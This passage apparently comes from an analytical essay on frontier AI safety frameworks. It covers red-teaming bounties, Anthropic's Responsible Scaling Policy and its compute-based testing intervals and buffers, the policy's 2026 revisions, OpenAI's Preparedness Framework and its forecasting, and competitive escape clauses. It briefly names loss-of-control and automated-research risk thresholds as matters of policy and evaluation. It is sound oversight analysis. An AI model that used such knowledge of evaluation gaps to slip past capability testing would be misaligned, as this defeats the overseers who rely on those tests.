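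Labs were much quicker to adopt red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues wanted developers to do this before release, publish their methods and pay outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a model. Anthropic now runs a bounty programme of this kind with hundreds of participants. Anthropic (2026) reports that in February 2026 it set a goal of building a largely automated method that finds more weaknesses than all the participants combined.

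The proposal for testing was to build tools that search across many prompts for unknown abilities, because a fixed set of questions measures only what someone already thought to ask. Progress on testing was slower. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, researchers had known since 2022 that chain-of-thought prompting could raise a model's scores on some tasks from chance to near-perfect.

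Researchers studied abrupt jumps, as the paper had recommended, and their work produced much of what is now known about scoring, thresholds and forecasts. No lab has yet found a warning sign of these jumps that is reliable enough to base a safety policy on, though Anthropic's first policy assumed that something close to one existed.

### Testing at set increases in compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Anthropic called its approach "building the airplane while flying it" and left most details of the upper levels for later, because those levels described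 systems that did not exist.

Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, to avoid passing a level unnoticed. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique lets a lab reach the same performance with half the operations, a run with the old number of operations counts double. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

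The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests are meant to give a warning from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, the lab tests at just under 100 units and finds nothing, then tests again at just under 400 and gets the warning. Effective compute can then grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. At a growth rate of ninefold a year, the lab has a little over two months.

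The scheme works only if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough to be detected in weaker models. Suppose a lab tests models at 150 and 600 units of compute and counts a model as dangerous if it succeeds at some harmful task half the time, as the larger model does. If success rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenfold increase in compute, the smaller model succeeds about 7 per cent of the time, which a test of 100 tasks should detect. If the same rise takes only a doubling of compute, the smaller model succeeds about once in 6,500 attempts, and the lab would probably not detect the ability until it tested the larger model, which would already be dangerous.

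Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer after a year. When it reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed around the sixfold margin, and it acknowledged that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. The revised policy kept the fourfold interval, extended the time limit to six months, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling would do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", though it thought precise forecasts might become necessary later.

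This fits poorly with Anthropic's argument 19 months earlier that sudden and unpredictable changes were a reason to train large models. The two statements could both be true, since particular skills can jump while the abilities that safety tests measure improve gradually. But the company emphasised surprise when explaining why it had to build frontier models, then emphasised smooth progress to explain why it could manage without a buffer. A careful lab would assume smooth progress only where a surprise would do little harm.

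### OpenAI's hope of forecasting risks

After making forecasts for GPT-4, OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, listed forecasting catastrophic risks alongside tracking, evaluating and protecting against them.

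A forecast of dangerous capabilities made before training would be much more useful to a safety team than a test made afterwards, because the team could build defences before the model existed. But it would be much harder to make than the GPT-4 forecasts, which predicted loss and performance on short programming problems that small models could sometimes solve. For hacking or biological weapons, a forecaster must first find a test that small models sometimes pass and that measures the danger people care about.

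In 2026 labs still relied mostly on testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then one of its upcoming models, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI may have expected something of the kind, but it acted because of results from a model it had already built.

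This kind of warning is still useful. OpenAI learned of the problem before release and told the public almost immediately. But the warning came far too late to influence the decision whether to train the model, which forecasts made before training were meant to inform.

### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It said that the political climate had turned against regulation, that the strictest requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone, and that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Staff could sometimes tell that a model was close to a threshold but not whether it had passed it. In biology, the company's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory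 trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished.

This problem can arise whether or not progress is smooth. A gradual rise can make a threshold harder to use because there is no obvious moment to act. Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. That is a sensible rule for one company, but Anthropic admitted that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments and competitors to act too.

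The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer sets a testing interval in terms of compute. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute increases about threefold in six months, so the longest gap between reports is similar to the old interval, which was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

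If progress accelerated, a compute-based rule would automatically have required more frequent tests, whereas the new rule relies on staff noticing that a model has become significantly more capable and writing the extra analysis. The policy's example of a doubling in the rate of progress is annual growth in effective compute rising from ninefold to 81-fold. At that rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months.

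Under one of the policy's definitions, such a doubling also counts as automated research if AI doing AI research is a plausible main cause and further acceleration seems likely. The policy's strictest recommendations apply at that point. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to define, and revised it in both April and July. METR's October estimate that progress had roughly doubled illustrates the difficulty. METR used a recent period as its baseline, while the policy's baseline is the progress that would have happened without much help from AI, and the choice between them could determine whether the result meets the threshold.

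The commitment to pause has changed as well. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors at that level can make such a case. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises.

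OpenAI has a similar escape clause. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses make a lab's safety requirements depend partly on what its competitors do, so a lab can measure a dangerous ability correctly and in good time and still go ahead because a competitor has.

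Rivals have also copied one another's precautions. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these requirements. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.
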